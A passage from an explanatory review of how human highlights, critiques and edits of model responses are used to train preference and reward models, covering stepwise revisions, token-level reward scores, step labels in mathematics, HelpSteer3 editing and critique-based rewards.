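The stepwise model's 169-point lead over the model trained on ordinary preferences implies that it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The interval is wide, however, and at its low end the lead almost disappears. The gap was larger in a much bigger set of comparisons judged by a language model. Stepwise pairs lead full rewrites by only 22 points, which could easily be chance, so splitting the revision into steps may not matter.

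Highlighting added only 9% to the annotation time, so these results seem well worth the extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that one highlight per response might be enough, because the random sample of 277 stepwise pairs did nearly as well as all 1,303. But most of the sampled pairs came from the middle of a chain, where the model had already fixed other highlighted faults. The "first edit" row, where the model scored 1525, is closer to what a single highlight would provide.

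Pairs this similar can also cause trouble in training. Training on the stepwise pairs with direct preference optimization, the standard method, sometimes made the model break down completely, so the researchers used a variant designed for small contrasts. They also point out that a half-finished revision may be worse than the original, for example if only its first paragraph has a new style.

### The missing control

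None of the seven models was trained on rewrites made without human highlights. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain over ordinary preferences comes from the highlights and how much comes from asking a model to improve its own answers and training it to prefer the results. A fair test would have the model revise the same responses once with the annotators' highlights, once with highlights in random places, and once with only an instruction to do better.

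Two experiments with written feedback suggest that the guidance matters. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a feedback model on critiques from people and AI systems, then had other models revise their own outputs with and without its comments. They trained those models on the revisions and compared the trained models with the originals. Models trained on revisions made with comments won 57–67% of comparisons. Those trained on revisions made without comments won only 33–48%, so rewriting alone seems to have made them worse. However, all five tasks involved images, audio or video, and the feedback described faults in words instead of marking spans.

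Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on text in *HelpSteer3*, training one model to edit responses using written feedback and another to edit without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the unedited responses scored 85.0, edits without feedback 84.5 and edits with feedback 86.4. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that feedback helps. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without feedback scored higher than editing with it (67.4 against 64.4). If highlights work the same way, they would be most useful on hard questions, where a model can't easily find its own mistakes.

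### Learning local scores from whole-response labels

Some researchers doubt that people need to mark spans. A reward model trained on enough good and bad responses may learn to locate where a response goes wrong without span labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a paper from Meta, develops this idea as Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM).

A typical reward model produces a number after every token, but ordinary training uses only the last one, and the earlier numbers are close to noise. Nikulkov trains the model so that each number predicts the final score from the text so far. The training data are ordinary preference pairs, and the loss has two extra terms:

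loss = preference loss + 0.1 × sum of (score at a token − score at the next token)² + 0.01 × sum of (score at a token − final score)²

The first extra term discourages sudden jumps, and the second pulls every score towards the final one. The score should therefore jump only when a token changes how good the response is likely to be. If the score for the tower answer were 0.9 before the sentence about the height and −0.5 after it, that sentence would get −1.4. In a real example, a model listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the correct ones followed, although nobody had marked any errors.

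To measure this, Nikulkov gave reward models only the first half of each of two responses and checked whether they could predict the winner. An ordinary model based on Llama 3.1 8B was right 51% of the time and the TCRM version 85%, though the two were equally accurate on full responses. But a model can predict the winner without finding an error. A careless tone in the opening, for example, may predict a low final score even if every sentence so far is true.

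ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, comes closer to span annotation. TCRM's average F1 was 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the best earlier method that learned only from final results (43.2). A model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, but it was nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which also tries to get step scores from final results, gives a lower average of 56.6 for a model with step supervision on problems from the same four sources. Step labels seem to help models locate errors, but how much is uncertain.

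TCRM's local scores did not lead to better answers. Nikulkov used them in training as the running prediction of the reward, which normally requires a second model. This cut peak memory use by 27% and time per training step by 19%. A language model judge preferred answers from a version of this set-up in 33.7% of comparisons and answers from standard training in 34.3%. In these runs, the reward still came at the end of the response, so nobody has yet tested TCRM's scores as sentence-by-sentence rewards.

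Methods that derive local scores from whole-response labels can only find faults that affected those labels. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors had little effect on people's overall ratings, and crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confidently worded text. Training on such judgements doesn't teach a reward model to lower its score at a confident false claim. A person or a program has to check the claim and label it. These methods are more promising for faults that readers notice anyway, such as rambling or a change of topic.

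### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers have used labels on parts of a response longest in mathematics. Annotators judge each step of a solution, and a "process reward model" learns to predict their judgments. The best-known dataset of human step labels is PRM800K, released with the 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), models trained on it consistently beat models that judge only the complete solution, but the cost of annotation is the bottleneck.

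The labels usually record only the position of the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that it becomes unclear what "correct" means after that point, since a later step can follow logically from a false one. The same problem arose in the translation experiment with text after the first error.

Researchers have largely replaced human step labels with automatic ones. One method has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the known answer. If nine of ten attempts succeed when started just before a step, but only one of ten succeeds when started just after it, the step is probably wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that these labels can be worse than those from people or a language model judge, but that it helps to keep only the labels on which several methods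 agree.

Many developers avoid step labels and instead reward the model when its final answer passes a check. This is cheap and common in mathematics and coding, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it doesn't show which step caused a failure. It is also hard to apply to an essay or a piece of medical advice, which has no final answer to check. Human labels on parts of a response are therefore more likely to be worth paying for in open-ended writing than in mathematics.

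### Highlights, critiques and edits

Annotators can also explain what is wrong in a written critique, or fix the response themselves. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the labels might be:

| Form | Label | What a model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight with a reason | "450 metres": factually wrong | The right height, and that the stairs are missing |
| Critique | "The height is wrong, and the answer ignores the question about the stairs." | The right height |
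| Edit | "The tower is 330 metres tall, and visitors can take the stairs to the second level." | Why the annotator made the changes |

Critiques and edits can both address omissions, their main advantage over highlights, but they take more effort. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that direct editing is mentally demanding and hard to do at scale. Writing an answer from scratch takes even longer, at about 15 minutes per question in the dataset that QA-Feedback is based on.

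The HelpSteer3 project shows how critiques and edits can go wrong. Annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about each response, and a separate group edited the response using comments from up to three annotators. Wang and colleagues found that many of the early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits tended to shorten the text, probably because deleting is easier than writing. The researchers had the work redone and kept the bad edits as losing examples in preference pairs.

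A model trained to imitate edits can also learn to copy the original response, because careful editors leave most of a response alone and copying it matches most of the words in the edit. The first editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when given comments on clear faults. It stopped doing this after the researchers trained it on pairs in which a good edit was ranked above an unchanged response.

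The finished system combined several drafts, comments and edits. In a small human test, people preferred its answer to the original in 16 of 44 valid cases, preferred the original in 7 and saw no difference in 21. If people had no real preference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers also used the system's final answers to train the model that had written the original drafts, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the best of several drafts, which raises scores even without editing.

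Critiques can also improve a reward model. Many recent reward models write a short critique of two responses before choosing one. Training usually rewards them only for the choice, which they can get right half the time by guessing, so a bad critique often earns a full reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, added human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 preference pairs. From these, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique should make, and to label each point in a new critique as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

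score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Suppose a critique of the tower answer should mention the wrong height, the repeated dates and the missing stairs. If it points out the wrong height, doesn't mention the stairs and claims that nothing is repeated, it scores 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. The reward model gets this score as a bonus only when it also picks the right response. The helper also generates lists for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, so a small amount of human writing affects the whole dataset.

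| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewards for the right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rewards for the choice and the critique | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating the critiques helped little or even did harm, so the benefit depends on how a team uses them. Training with the new reward model also improved a model that writes responses. It scored 42.8 on AlpacaEval and 21.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.5 and 19.2 when the reward model had learned from choices alone. Results improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 12,000. However, a much stronger language model had turned the critiques into lists of points and labelled the examples for the helper. Li and colleagues didn't test how well that stronger model would have done without the human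 critiques, so some of the improvement may be due to the model itself.

Writing a critique doesn't necessarily make annotators agree more about which response is better. In Ji and colleagues' data, agreement on text responses was 73.2% without written feedback and 74.1% with it. Agreement rose by about five to eight points on tasks with images, sound or video, perhaps because annotators had more separate qualities to weigh.

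Expert edits are most valuable for faults that are hard to define but that a skilled person can fix. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used professional writers' edits of AI-generated paragraphs to train a reward model for writing quality. They also trained a model to find and rewrite weak spans. When the reward model was used to choose among the edited versions, experts ranked its choices best on average for fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and for text from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The preference was stronger for fiction and for GPT-4o. Most of the training data was fiction and none of it came from Llama, so improving another kind of writing will probably require new edits from people who know it well.
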